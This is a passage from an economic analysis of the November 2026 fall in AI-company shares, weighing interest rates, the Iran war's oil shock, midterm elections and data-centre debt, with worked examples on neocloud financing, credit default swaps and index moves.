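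This disagreement affects how far the Fed can be blamed for the November crash. If the Fed affects shares mainly through bond yields, it is hard to blame for losses on a day when yields fall. But if it also makes investors less willing to take risks, it can hurt shares even when yields don't rise. The evidence for the second effect is mixed. According to Liberty Street Economics, the risk premium was about 25 basis points higher after Fed surprises, but this happened after surprises in both directions and could have been chance.

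Interest rate surprises explain only a small part of how share prices move, even in the minutes after a Fed announcement. In Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's data, they accounted for between 6% and 26% of the variation, depending on the measure used. *Monetary Policy without Moving Interest Rates* (Boehm and Kroner, 2024) likewise found that the usual measures explain surprisingly little. Investors may also be reacting to what the Fed says about the economy or about how it will respond to future problems.

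These estimates are all for the stock market as a whole. AI shares should be more sensitive to interest rates if most of their profits lie far in the future, and growth shares have reacted more strongly to Fed surprises in some samples. But *U.S. Economy and Global Stock Markets* (2025) reports that growth shares, such as those on the Nasdaq, rise more than others when the Fed eases and fall less when it tightens. The paper attributes this to their more distant profits, which can explain the larger gains but not the smaller losses. The losses may be smaller because the Fed often raises rates when business is good, and growth companies benefit most from a boom.

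### Borrowing by the largest companies

Higher rates also raise the cost of building data centres, but the effect depends on who is paying. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have mostly paid for theirs out of profits from their other businesses. They planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, according to Fortune's October report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

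Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. At Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026 it was:

$42.3 billion − $51.4 billion = −$9.1 billion

Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its capital spending had more than doubled from $24 billion a year earlier, and the company expects it to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, though the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

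Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). To meet its plan for 2026, it had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. If its operations brought in as much cash as in the third quarter, it would be $21 billion to $31 billion short in the fourth quarter.

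Higher interest rates still cost Alphabet very little directly. An extra percentage point of interest on $28.7 billion of notes comes to $287 million a year. Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, so the extra interest would take less than 0.2% of a year's profit at that pace. Even if Alphabet borrowed $100 billion, an extra point would take only about 0.6%.

Shareholders may have to supply the money themselves, which is a bigger problem for them. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, roughly 2% of the company's value in late October. New shares leave existing owners with a smaller part of future profits. The analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was funding AI "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash", and said the problem was how to pay for AI, not weak demand.

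Shares in Meta and Alphabet fell after their October results. Meta lost 7% on 22 October, although its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts. Alphabet lost nearly 13% a week later, erasing more than $500 billion of its market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Its cloud revenue had doubled, but investors were worried about Google Search, which had grown more slowly than analysts expected, as well as about cash flow. No plausible increase in Alphabet's interest bill could justify a loss of that size.

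Large companies could still borrow easily in the days before the crash. On 2 November Alphabet set out to raise €6 billion in bonds, and Oracle began raising about $20 billion in shares and bonds. Oracle was one of 17 companies to offer relatively safe corporate bonds in the US that day, the most since September, according to JRJ's Chinese-language report *Tech giants keep borrowing for AI* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

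Meta followed on 3 November with $15 billion of dollar bonds. The next day it offered its first bonds in euros, with maturities of four to 38 years, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026). Investors placed a record volume of orders, but Meta paid 1.4 times what Alphabet did, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. This probably refers to the extra yield each company paid above a benchmark rate. Lenders were therefore willing to finance AI, but they were already charging some companies more than others.

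Lenders have good reason to be more cautious than shareholders, because if AI succeeds beyond all expectations, shareholders may make a fortune while lenders get only the agreed interest. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at the insurer Allianz, made this point in June about SpaceX, which had sold $25 billion of bonds days after its stock market debut. "Equity investors, you can take them to Mars," he said, whereas bond investors ask for their interest payments. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reports that the bonds were losing value within days.

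### What one extra point of interest does to a neocloud

Neoclouds have no profits from a search engine or social network to fund their data centres, so they depend on rental income to repay their lenders. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a neocloud that wants to keep growing must borrow often, each time at the current interest rate.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $1 billion and borrows $800 million of it. The data centre earns $110 million a year after running costs and depreciation of its chips, but before interest.

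| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $72 million | $38 million |
| 10% | $80 million | $30 million |
| 16% | $128 million | −$18 million |

One extra percentage point of interest cuts the company's profit by 21%, and the company makes a loss if the rate is above 13.75%. A company that paid the full $1 billion from its own cash would earn $110 million at any interest rate, although at higher rates it could have earned more by lending the money instead.

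At least some of CoreWeave's debt had already reached the bottom row of the table. *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026) reports that the company's unsecured bonds due in 2031 and 2032 yielded more than 16% on 15 October. CoreWeave didn't have to pay that rate on these bonds, because their interest was already fixed. But an investor who can earn 16% by buying an old CoreWeave bond won't accept 9% on a similar new one.

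CoreWeave had more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). If it refinanced all of that at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay over $500 million more in interest each year. The immediate effect is smaller because the debt comes due over several years and some of the obligations may not be loans.

The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt is a good measure of how risky lenders consider it. In this insurance, called a credit default swap, the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying more of this protection against CoreWeave and Oracle in mid-October, when the price for CoreWeave passed 1,000 basis points a year. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence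 said that level is generally a sign of distress.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points on 5 November, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report. It briefly rose to 1,534 basis points on 25 November, after AI shares had begun to recover, according to Cailian Press' Chinese-language report *AI debt risk surges* (2026). The same report says the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and Nvidia also set records.

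| Company | Yearly cost of insuring $1,000 of debt | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $14 | 24 November | Cailian Press |
| Intel | about $15 | 5 November | Ya Libnan |
| Oracle | about $36 | 24 November | Cailian Press |
| CoreWeave | about $127 | 5 November | Ya Libnan |
| CoreWeave | about $153 | 25 November, at its highest | Cailian Press |

*CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives a lower peak for CoreWeave on 25 November, of 1,314 basis points.

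Both prices imply that CoreWeave was more likely than not to default within five years. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a yearly fee of about 15% covers a default chance of roughly one in four each year, or more than 70% over five years. The true chance is probably much lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. CoreWeave's management says its $104 billion of orders can cover its debt commitments. Part of that income depends on CoreWeave having enough capacity and delivering the service, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). If CoreWeave still has to build some of that capacity, it may have to borrow more before it can collect the money.

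Adding insurance prices to a Treasury yield of about 5% also gives a rough estimate of the interest rate each company would pay on a new five-year loan: 6.4% for Nvidia, 8.6% for Oracle and about 20% for CoreWeave at its worst. The same method gives 15% to 16% for CoreWeave in mid-October, close to the yield on its bonds.

Most of CoreWeave's borrowing cost is therefore a risk premium. A quarter-point cut by the Fed would lower a 16% rate to 15.75% if lenders stayed as worried as before. The price of insuring its debt rose about four points between mid-October and its peak in late November, while Treasury yields ended close to where they had started.

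The Fed may still be partly responsible, because higher rates can also raise the risk premium by making heavily indebted companies more likely to run out of money. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) dates investors' worries about neocloud financing to the rise in US rates in late summer. If financing is the problem, shares in companies that depend on borrowing should fall the most. Between 6 October and 5 November, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 12%.

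The damage can also spread to companies with little debt. If lenders turn CoreWeave away, it buys fewer chips, and Nvidia loses sales even though it could easily borrow itself. Customers may also become more careful. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects run by Nebius and two other suppliers.

### The direct effects of expensive oil

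American data centres use a lot of electricity but very little oil. Natural gas generates about 40% of US electricity and oil less than 1%. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, and most keep diesel generators for power cuts, but these generators run for only a few hours in a normal year. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also cut off gas shipments from Qatar, a major exporter, and pushed up gas prices abroad. US gas prices are less exposed because the country's export terminals can ship only a limited amount.

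Even a noticeable rise in electricity prices would do less harm than a small rise in interest rates. The $1 billion data centre in the earlier example might use 25 megawatts of power. At $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $15 million a year:

25 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $15.3 million

Electricity prices had risen by about 5% over the past year, according to Fed governor Lisa Cook. That would add less than $0.8 million to this data centre's yearly costs, which is less than a tenth of the $8 million that an extra percentage point of interest would add. The war probably caused only part of the increase in electricity prices.

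Dearer oil adds little to the cost of building AI data centres. Diesel for lorries and cranes costs more, and so do some materials that take a lot of energy to make, but chips and electrical equipment account for most of the cost. Many of the chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, which import nearly all their fuel, so the war may have raised chip prices a little, though scarcity has almost certainly raised them far more.

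Expensive petrol could also reduce Alphabet and Meta's advertising revenue. A household that buys 15 gallons a week spends $780 more a year when the price rises by a dollar a gallon. If households buy less of other things as a result, shops may spend less on advertising. Google Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, compared with the 15% analysts had expected for the third.

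But expensive petrol is unlikely to be the main reason for that slowdown. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh estimated that US consumer spending was growing by more than 3% a year in the third quarter, and Meta's revenue was higher than expected. A general fall in advertising would have hurt Meta too. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors pointed to the fear that AI would replace Google's search engine. Advertising could still suffer later if expensive petrol and weak hiring make people spend less.

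Fear could be a more powerful direct channel. Investors who worry that the war will spread may demand a higher return for owning any risky asset, known as a risk premium. For the fast-growing company in the first example, a rise of 0.17 percentage points in the risk premium lowers its value as much as the same rise in interest rates, and the premium can rise that much in a day. Profits far in the future are especially vulnerable. Liberty Street Economics found that between 1988 and 2020, investors on average wanted a premium of about 3.6% a year for payouts 15 years away, and almost none for the nearest ones.

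Nobody can observe this premium directly, so it is easy to blame for any fall that has no other explanation. War fears should also affect the shares of airlines, banks and other companies. If AI shares fall alone while oil is getting cheaper, fear of the war is a poor explanation.

### Why AI shares rose during seven months of war

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October, after seven months of war and three weeks after the Fed raised rates. It is surprising that AI companies' shares were doing so well if expensive oil and higher rates are so bad for them.

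The index did not rise steadily over those seven months. It had a correction in March, the first full month of the war, and nearly had another in late July as Brent climbed back above $100. It set records in June while oil was getting cheaper. This pattern fits the idea that oil shocks hurt technology shares, but two falls are not much evidence, and there was also a sharp sell-off in June after the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said it would slow down its AI memory business.

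The better answer is that profit forecasts rose as well. In the pricing formula, a higher growth rate can more than make up for a higher discount rate. Suppose that investors raise both for the fast-growing company, and later lose faith in the extra growth:

| Stage | Discount rate | Expected growth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 9% | 6% | $33.3 |
| At the record | 9.5% | 6.7% | $35.7 |
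| After investors doubt the forecast | 9.5% | 6% | $28.6 |

The share rises by 7% although interest rates have gone up, then falls by 20% on a day when rates don't move, entirely because investors lose faith in growth. But it ends up at $28.6, well below its pre-war price, because the discount rate is higher. Without the increase in rates, it would have climbed to $43.5 and then dropped to $33.3.

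So high interest rates can hold share prices down for months without causing the eventual crash or making it steeper. In this example, prices would have fallen slightly more with lower rates, by 23%, because investors would have been paying more for the growth they later stopped believing in.

This argument could explain almost any share price, so it needs evidence that forecasts really had risen, and there is some. Ma reported that in late June JPMorgan raised its year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,600 to 7,800, citing strong earnings estimates. The bank warned that tighter monetary policy could limit how much investors would pay for those earnings, and it assumed the Fed would not raise rates in 2026. The Fed did raise them, but the index still reached about 7,800 on 6 October.

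The research firm Capital Economics also said in June that strong earnings had sustained the AI boom, unlike the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when unprofitable start-ups soared. But it thought investors' forecasts were becoming unrealistic, and expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. The firm was right that the rally was fragile, but the index started falling months earlier than it predicted, and from a lower peak.

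By late October investors had begun to worry about how much the growth in AI computing would cost. Alphabet's shares fell for this reason, even though Google's cloud results showed that customers wanted AI computing power and the cloud business's profit margin had widened to 36.2%. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters on 5 November that the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI".

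Higher interest rates also take time to raise companies' borrowing costs. A neocloud with fixed-rate debt doesn't pay the higher rate until it needs its next loan, and a technology giant doesn't pay it until its own cash no longer covers its spending. Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by the second quarter and Meta's turned negative in the third, so both companies needed outside money just as it was becoming more expensive.

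## How much of the November fall did interest rates and the war cause?

Interest rates and the Iran war probably did not trigger the crash of 5 November 2026. Treasury yields fell that day, and oil rose too little to explain more than about a quarter of the loss. But high rates had already weakened companies that borrow to build data centres, and expectations that the Fed would raise rates further may have helped start the second slide a week later.

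### Triggers and underlying conditions

Interest rates can act as a trigger, which is news that starts a fall on a particular day, or as a condition, which may last for months and affect how far prices drop once they start falling. A bad inflation report can push yields up and shares down within minutes, while a year of expensive borrowing can leave companies unable to cope with other bad news.

Suppose a company has borrowed $800 million for a data centre, and the state stops construction for a year. The company earns nothing from the building in that time but still pays interest, which comes to $72 million at a rate of 9% and $128 million at 16%. The state's decision triggers the loss, and the higher rate makes it $56 million larger.

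That loss can't be divided neatly between the two causes. The company would have avoided the whole $128 million without the delay, and $56 million of it with the lower rate. Those amounts add up to $184 million, more than the company lost.

The same problem affects any estimate of how much of the crash interest rates caused. Daily prices can give a rough idea of how much the changes in yields and oil on 5 November mattered, but they are much less useful for estimating how far AI shares would have fallen if rates had been low all year.

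### Four explanations for the crash

Most reports on 5 November blamed the elections. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, pointed to the governorships the Democrats had won and said "the slowdown of the data center buildout is the real key theme", according to Ya Libnan. Governors matter because state and local governments grant many of the permits data centres need. Gioino reported that voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow data-centre construction, especially in Ohio.

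Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028, though the actual loss might be far smaller. A chipmaker that makes half its sales in the United States would lose 15% of its total sales if its US sales fell by 30%. If investors saw an even chance of that loss and thought it would be permanent, they might mark the shares down by about 7.5%.

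Nvidia lost 9.3% on 5 November and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%. The elections could justify a large fall in chipmakers' shares only if investors expected lasting damage. If builders finished their data centres a year late or moved them to friendlier states, chipmakers would lose much less.

Another explanation is that borrowing had become too expensive. Reuters reported that higher interest rates had already limited smaller firms' ability to raise funds, so a construction delay could force "a chaotic reckoning" among them. The Associated Press reported in *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) that AI shares had swung for months on worries about borrowing costs, and that the elections added "another challenge". Both reports treated high rates mainly as a condition that made the election news more dangerous.

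In his post of 31 October, Robin Brooks blamed the war for the fall in share prices before the elections. He argued that fear of new US attacks on Iran was pushing down the S&P 500, gold, silver and French government bonds and raising the price of oil. He compared daily changes in Brent and the S&P 500 over 30-day periods and found that shares had consistently tended to fall when oil rose. He expected shares to recover quickly once the danger passed.

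Finally, AI shares may have become so expensive that almost any bad news would have set off a crash. Nvidia's shares rose by 239%, 171% and 39% in the three years before 2026, according to the Associated Press. Together, those gains multiplied the share price almost thirteenfold. Analysts told Reuters that the declines weren't entirely surprising after such gains.

The explanation that AI shares fell because their prices were already high is hard to disprove, since it doesn't predict when they should fall or what news should cause the fall. But it helps explain why they dropped after events as different as the elections, the scandal at Nvidia and the report about OpenAI's revenue.

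Analysts gave most of these explanations after prices had moved, which makes them less reliable. Commentators cited the election results to explain both a 1.6% rise in the S&P 500 on Wednesday 4 November and a 4.4% fall the next day. Brooks deserves more credit for making a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

### How bonds and oil moved on 5 November

The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% in the crash, and the two-year yield fell by 12 basis points. Both should have jumped if fear of higher interest rates had triggered the crash. If investors had expected the drop in the ten-year yield to last, the pricing formula for shares implies that it would have raised the value of a fast-growing company by about 2%.

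The Fed triggered a fall in share prices on 18 December 2024 by signalling fewer rate cuts than investors had expected. The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 3.6% that day, and the ten-year yield rose by about 0.1 percentage points. On 5 November 2026 the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, had its largest increase since December 2024, according to Ya Libnan, but this time bond yields fell.

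Yields fell even though several pieces of news that day should have pushed them up. Fewer Americans had applied for unemployment benefits, and the Bank of England raised its main rate for the first time in three years. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reports that two regional Fed presidents, Beth Hammack of Cleveland and Thomas Barkin of Richmond, hinted at further rate increases.

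The order of events also suggests that falling shares pushed yields down. Treasury prices started the day weak and then rose, according to dpa-AFX's *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Slumps To Lowest Level In Almost Two Months* (2026). Shares weakened over the same period. Just after trading began, the Dow was up 265 points and the S&P 500 was down only 0.4%, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Investors who sold shares as the losses grew probably put some of the money into bonds.

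Investors had other reasons to buy bonds too. In *Bond market bounces as investors flee to safety*, Pringle (2026) linked the previous day's demand for Treasuries to expectations of fiscal gridlock, which would make big tax cuts or spending increases less likely. Brooks thought investors were also buying Treasuries because they feared a new debt crisis in Europe. The fall in yields is therefore a poor measure of how frightened investors were about AI, but it meant that long-term borrowing was getting cheaper for the US government on the day AI shares crashed.

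The case for the war as a trigger is slightly stronger, because Brent crude rose 3.9% on 5 November, closing at $98.29. The day before, it had fallen $8.98 to $94.62 as investors bet that the Republican defeat could hasten the end of the war, according to AsiaOne's *Oil slumps after midterm election rebuke to Trump* (2026). By 5 November they were less hopeful. The political risk consultancy Eurasia Group cut its estimate of the chance of a negotiated agreement from 20% to 10% and put the chance of renewed US strikes at 60%, according to Shipping Tribune's *Oil Prices Rebound Sharply After Brutal Midweek Rout*.

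The previous day's rally gives a rough idea of how much this could have hurt shares. Suppose the fall in oil caused the whole 1.6% rise in the S&P 500 on Wednesday. Brent recovered $3.67 on Thursday, so the same relationship would give:

1.6% × 3.67 ÷ 8.98 ≈ 0.7%

The S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, more than six times as much. This estimate may be too low, because losses at some AI companies held the index back on Wednesday. The Dow, which has fewer AI companies, rose by 3% that day. Using the Dow's rise instead raises the estimate to about 1.2%, or roughly a quarter of the S&P 500's fall.

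Even the lower figure could be too high, because Wednesday's rally had other causes. The Swissquote analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya said investors in Europe and China hoped that a Democratic Congress would press Trump to undo some tariffs. US shares also tend to rise after midterm elections. But bad news about a war might frighten investors more than good news reassures them, so a quarter isn't a firm upper limit.

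In the days before the crash, AI shares were falling while investors were becoming less worried about oil, which is also evidence against the war as a cause. Brent dropped 7.6% on Monday 2 November, yet the Nasdaq 100 fell into a correction that day. Even after Thursday's rise, Brent was about 17% below the $118 it had reached on 30 October.

Brooks's forecast was only partly right. Shares rallied on 4 November when oil fell, but the recovery lasted one day. On 4 December the S&P 500 was about 3.6% below its election-day close, even though Brent had dropped from about $118 to below $92. Brooks could fairly argue that unrelated bad news about AI had cancelled out the relief, but that would also mean cheaper oil wasn't enough to keep the market up.

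### Which shares fell most

Asian markets offer a useful comparison because they opened on 5 November after the same US elections and plunge in oil prices. South Korea's Kospi and Taiwan's main index, which both depend heavily on chipmakers, fell by 5.3% and 3.2%. Japan's Nikkei lost 1.8%, and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, lost 15%. Hong Kong's main index rose 3.7%, India's 2.8% and Australia's 2.6%.

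Neither oil prices nor US interest rates easily explain that split. South Korea and India both import most of their oil, so cheaper crude should have helped both. Hong Kong ties its currency to the dollar and its interest rates closely follow the Fed's, yet its shares rose sharply. The markets that fell had many companies that make or finance AI hardware.

The selling in New York was much wider but followed a similar pattern. Nvidia and AMD fell sharply, as did companies that own data centres or supply them with power. The data centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell by more than 14% during the day, Reuters reported. Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for many of these data centres, lost only 2.2% each.

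Amazon and Alphabet, among the largest builders of data centres, had only small losses. A general rise in interest rates or fear should have hurt them more, because investors expect them, like Nvidia, to grow for many years. Fewer new data centres would reduce Nvidia's sales but leave Amazon with more cash. The small losses at the largest builders therefore suggest that the elections contributed more to the fall than rates or the war did.

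Some of the losses had political causes unrelated to data centres. SpaceX fell 11.4% and Tesla 9% in afternoon trading. Elon Musk runs both companies and had spent nearly half a billion dollars supporting Republicans. Investors worried that a Democratic Congress might investigate him.

Qualcomm's shares fell by 11% after its sales of smartphone chips missed forecasts, and Arm's fell by about 11% as technology companies reported weak earnings. The election news might have had a smaller effect without those results.

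Companies with no obvious connection to data centres fell too. JPMorgan and Boeing each lost about 4% that afternoon, and Caterpillar lost 5%. A rough calculation shows how far the selling spread. The Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion, or 6.4%, so its companies had been worth about $39 trillion. The whole US market lost about $3.2 trillion of its roughly $73 trillion. The loss outside the Nasdaq 100 was therefore:

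($3.2 trillion − $2.5 trillion) ÷ ($73 trillion − $39 trillion) ≈ 2%

So the average dollar invested outside the Nasdaq 100 lost about 2%, a third of the loss inside it. That average includes AI suppliers such as GE Vernova, so companies unrelated to AI probably lost less on average.

Renewed worry about the war could have caused part of that 2%, but AI can explain some of it too. Tim Holland, chief investment officer at Orion, called AI investment the biggest tailwind for the US economy over the previous three years. If construction slows, banks make fewer loans and Caterpillar sells fewer machines. Some investors may also have sold other shares to cover losses on AI.

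Gioino reported that four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were rising that day, but the Associated Press and Almazora reported that every sector was down in the afternoon. Gioino's figure may come from the morning, when most shares were still up.

If tight money had made the crash much worse, shares in companies that depend on debt should have fallen further than shares in companies that can borrow easily. The evidence from 5 November is mixed. Nebius fell 15%, but CoreWeave fell 9.8%, almost the same as Nvidia, even though insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about nine times as much as insuring Nvidia's. A company's exposure to a fall in data centre construction seems to have mattered more that day than its need to borrow.

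### The second slide

The evidence that interest rates contributed is stronger for the second slide, which began on 12 November. That day, the ten-year yield rose 11 basis points to 5.10%. Futures prices implied a nearly 70% chance of two Fed increases by the end of January, up from 11% a week earlier, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). Robert Tipp, head of global bonds at PGIM Credit, said investors had become complacent about the Fed and that inflation and jobs data had proved them wrong.

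Investors were also reacting that day to Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, and Brent crude rose by 1.6% to about $94 after Trump wrote, "We don't need a deal with Iran". With three kinds of bad news at once, the day's prices can't show which one mattered most.

Between 5 and 19 November, the two-year yield rose by about 0.34 percentage points and the S&P 500 fell by 2.4%. Studies of Fed surprises suggest that shares lose about 5% to 9% when expected rates rise by a full point. A 0.34-point rise would therefore lower shares by roughly 1.7% to 3.1%, so rates could explain most of the fall.

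The timing is less convincing evidence that interest rates caused the fall. The two-year yield jumped 17 basis points in one session before 12 November, while the S&P 500 was still recovering. Most of the decline in stocks came afterwards, when yields were edging down. Investors may have needed several days to absorb the worse outlook for rates, but something else could have caused the losses.

From Monday 16 to Thursday 19 November, the selling was no longer concentrated in technology. The Dow lost 6.2% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5%. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, lost 4.9%, according to ABC News. A problem limited to AI should have hit the Nasdaq hardest. The broad losses would fit a delayed reaction to higher expected rates, or a fear that falling AI investment would damage the whole economy.

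The bond market gives some support to the view that fear about the economy contributed to the fall. By the morning of 20 November, the ten-year yield was 4.98%, more than 13 basis points lower than a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *FXStreet Reports U.S. 10-Year Yield Below 5% Amid Global Selloff* (2026). The yield would probably have risen if investors had mainly been worried about further rate increases that week.

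The collapse on Friday 20 November was much easier to trace to AI. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.3% and the Dow by only 1.9%. Nvidia dropped by 13.8%, and if it made up 7% of the S&P 500, its fall alone took about one percentage point off the index. Interest rates and the war explain that day poorly, because yields fell again and most shares outside technology rose.

The war probably played only a small part in the second slide. Brent closed at $92.57 on 20 November, almost $6 lower than on the day of the first crash. Inflation had pushed up expected interest rates, but petrol accounted for only about a tenth of October's rise in consumer prices, even if the war had also raised some other costs.

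### What happened in earlier falls

If oil and interest rates drove AI shares, earlier falls should have followed the same pattern. Some did, but they were smaller than the fall on 5 November.

On 29 July oil surged after Trump threatened to hit Iran hard in response to a missile attack on US forces in Jordan. Long-term Treasury yields rose, partly because some investors doubted that Warsh would act against inflation. Short-term yields fell. CME Group linked the broad sell-off to fear of all-out war, but the losses in AI shares to worries that they were overvalued.

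Stocks had a smaller fall on Monday 28 September, while oil prices and Treasury yields rose. The S&P 500 lost nearly $700 billion in value as talks with Iran stalled, according to IBTimes UK's *$700B Wiped From the S&P 500 as Iran Talks Stall* (2026). Lisa Cook gave her warning about AI and inflation the same day.

By 22 October the pattern had changed. AI shares dropped and Treasury yields sank as investors looked for safety, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). Tipp blamed the escalation in the Middle East, France's debt problems and growing doubts about AI. But the Dow edged up, which suggests doubts about AI were the main cause of the fall in shares.

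| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Dow | Long-term Treasury yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | −1.7% | −2.2% | Rose |
| 28 September | −0.9% | −0.7% | Rose |
| 22 October | −2.6% | Slightly up | Fell |
| 5 November | −5.5% | −3.4% | Fell |
| 16–19 November | −5.0% | −6.2% | Fell |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −1.9% | Fell |

On the two days in July and September when oil and long-term yields rose together, the Dow and the Nasdaq fell by similar amounts. On the three worst days for AI shares in the table, yields fell and the Nasdaq lost far more than the Dow. Two days are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that shocks from oil and interest rates tend to hurt the whole market.

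The strongest evidence for the war's role is from 30 October, when Brent reached about $118 and the Nasdaq 100 fell by 2.33%. But Intel's shares also fell by more than 25% after the market opened, according to a photo caption in the Reuters report. A fall that large at a major chipmaker could have frightened investors in other AI companies regardless of the oil price.

AI shares had also crashed before the Fed started raising rates. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 4.2% on 5 June, its worst day since April 2025, according to Labia (2026, *Crunch time for markets as storm clouds gather*). The Fed's first increase came more than three months later, although investors may already have feared higher rates. Brent fell over June as a whole, but the monthly figure doesn't show how oil moved on 5 June.

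### How much worse high interest rates made the crash

The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 18% between its record on 6 October and its low on 20 November. The losses on 22 October, 5 November and 20 November compound to about 13%. Long-term yields fell on all three days, so a sudden rise in yields can't have caused most of the decline. Choosing the worst days overstates their share of the decline, because shares rose on some of the other days, but the worst days are also the ones that most need explaining.

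Yields reached a 24-year high in early October, at about the time the Nasdaq set its record, but by 20 November the ten-year yield was well below its October peak. If borrowing costs had affected AI shares only through the discount rate, that drop should have raised their prices. Their fall must have come mainly from lower expected profits or a higher risk premium.

High rates could still have contributed by weakening the companies that build data centres. Expensive borrowing is a plausible reason the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen so much further than the Nasdaq Composite by 5 November, but investors also worried about whether neoclouds' customers would keep spending.

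Neoclouds are too small to pull the index down by themselves. High rates would have had to hurt Nvidia and other large companies indirectly, for example by leading neoclouds to order fewer chips. Comparing chipmakers that sell mainly to neoclouds with those that sell mainly to Amazon or Microsoft would test this better than comparing CoreWeave with Nvidia.

Even a large effect in that test wouldn't show that AI shares would have fallen less if interest rates had been low. Low rates would have made it easier for neoclouds to survive a delay, but share prices would also have been higher before the fall.

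## Could a quick end to the Iran war rescue AI stocks?

A quick end to the Iran war would probably lift AI shares for a few days or weeks, but it is unlikely to reverse the crash of November 2026. Peace could lower oil prices almost at once, but interest rates would fall more slowly, and probably not by enough to offset AI shares' losses. The S&P 500 jumped after a tentative peace deal in June, then lost all of that gain within two weeks as investors worried about AI.

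### What Katie Martin wrote

Katie Martin's columns in the Financial Times only partly support the idea of a rescue. In her July column *Positive sentiment hides a reset in the markets* (2026), which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, she wrote that investors had treated the war as a passing event, and that its gradual easing had lowered oil prices and taken some pressure off central banks to raise rates. She added that if anything bursts investment bubbles, it is a sharp rise in the cost of money.

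Most of that column was about signs of a bubble in AI. After adjusting share valuations for what looked like exaggerated profit forecasts, the brokerage Panmure Liberum had found a bubble far bigger than any in US history. Martin also pointed out that Microsoft's shares had fallen about 20% that year and Meta's 11%, while an index of chipmakers had risen about 80%. Investors were already turning against the companies buying AI equipment, but not yet against its suppliers.

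Two days after the crash of 5 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that any reasonable person could see "the hallmarks of an unsustainable party in markets". In *AI fever recedes in the markets* (2026), which Al Bayan published on 21 November, she traced the change of mood to a collapse in Asian memory-chip shares during the summer. Since then, she wrote, bond investors had tired of technology companies' debts, the American public of giant data centres, and fund managers of weak governance at Nvidia.

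In that column, she mentions war only as one of the shocks that US shares had withstood since the pandemic, and she doesn't suggest that peace with Iran would bring the AI boom back. Her July column supports one part of the case for a rescue, that a calmer Gulf reduces the pressure on interest rates, but in November she blames problems that a peace deal would not solve.

### How quickly peace could lower oil prices

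Peace could rescue AI shares through interest rates only if it lowered the oil price and cheaper oil lowered inflation. The Federal Reserve would then have to respond by no longer raising rates, and Treasury yields would have to fall far enough to make AI companies noticeably more valuable.

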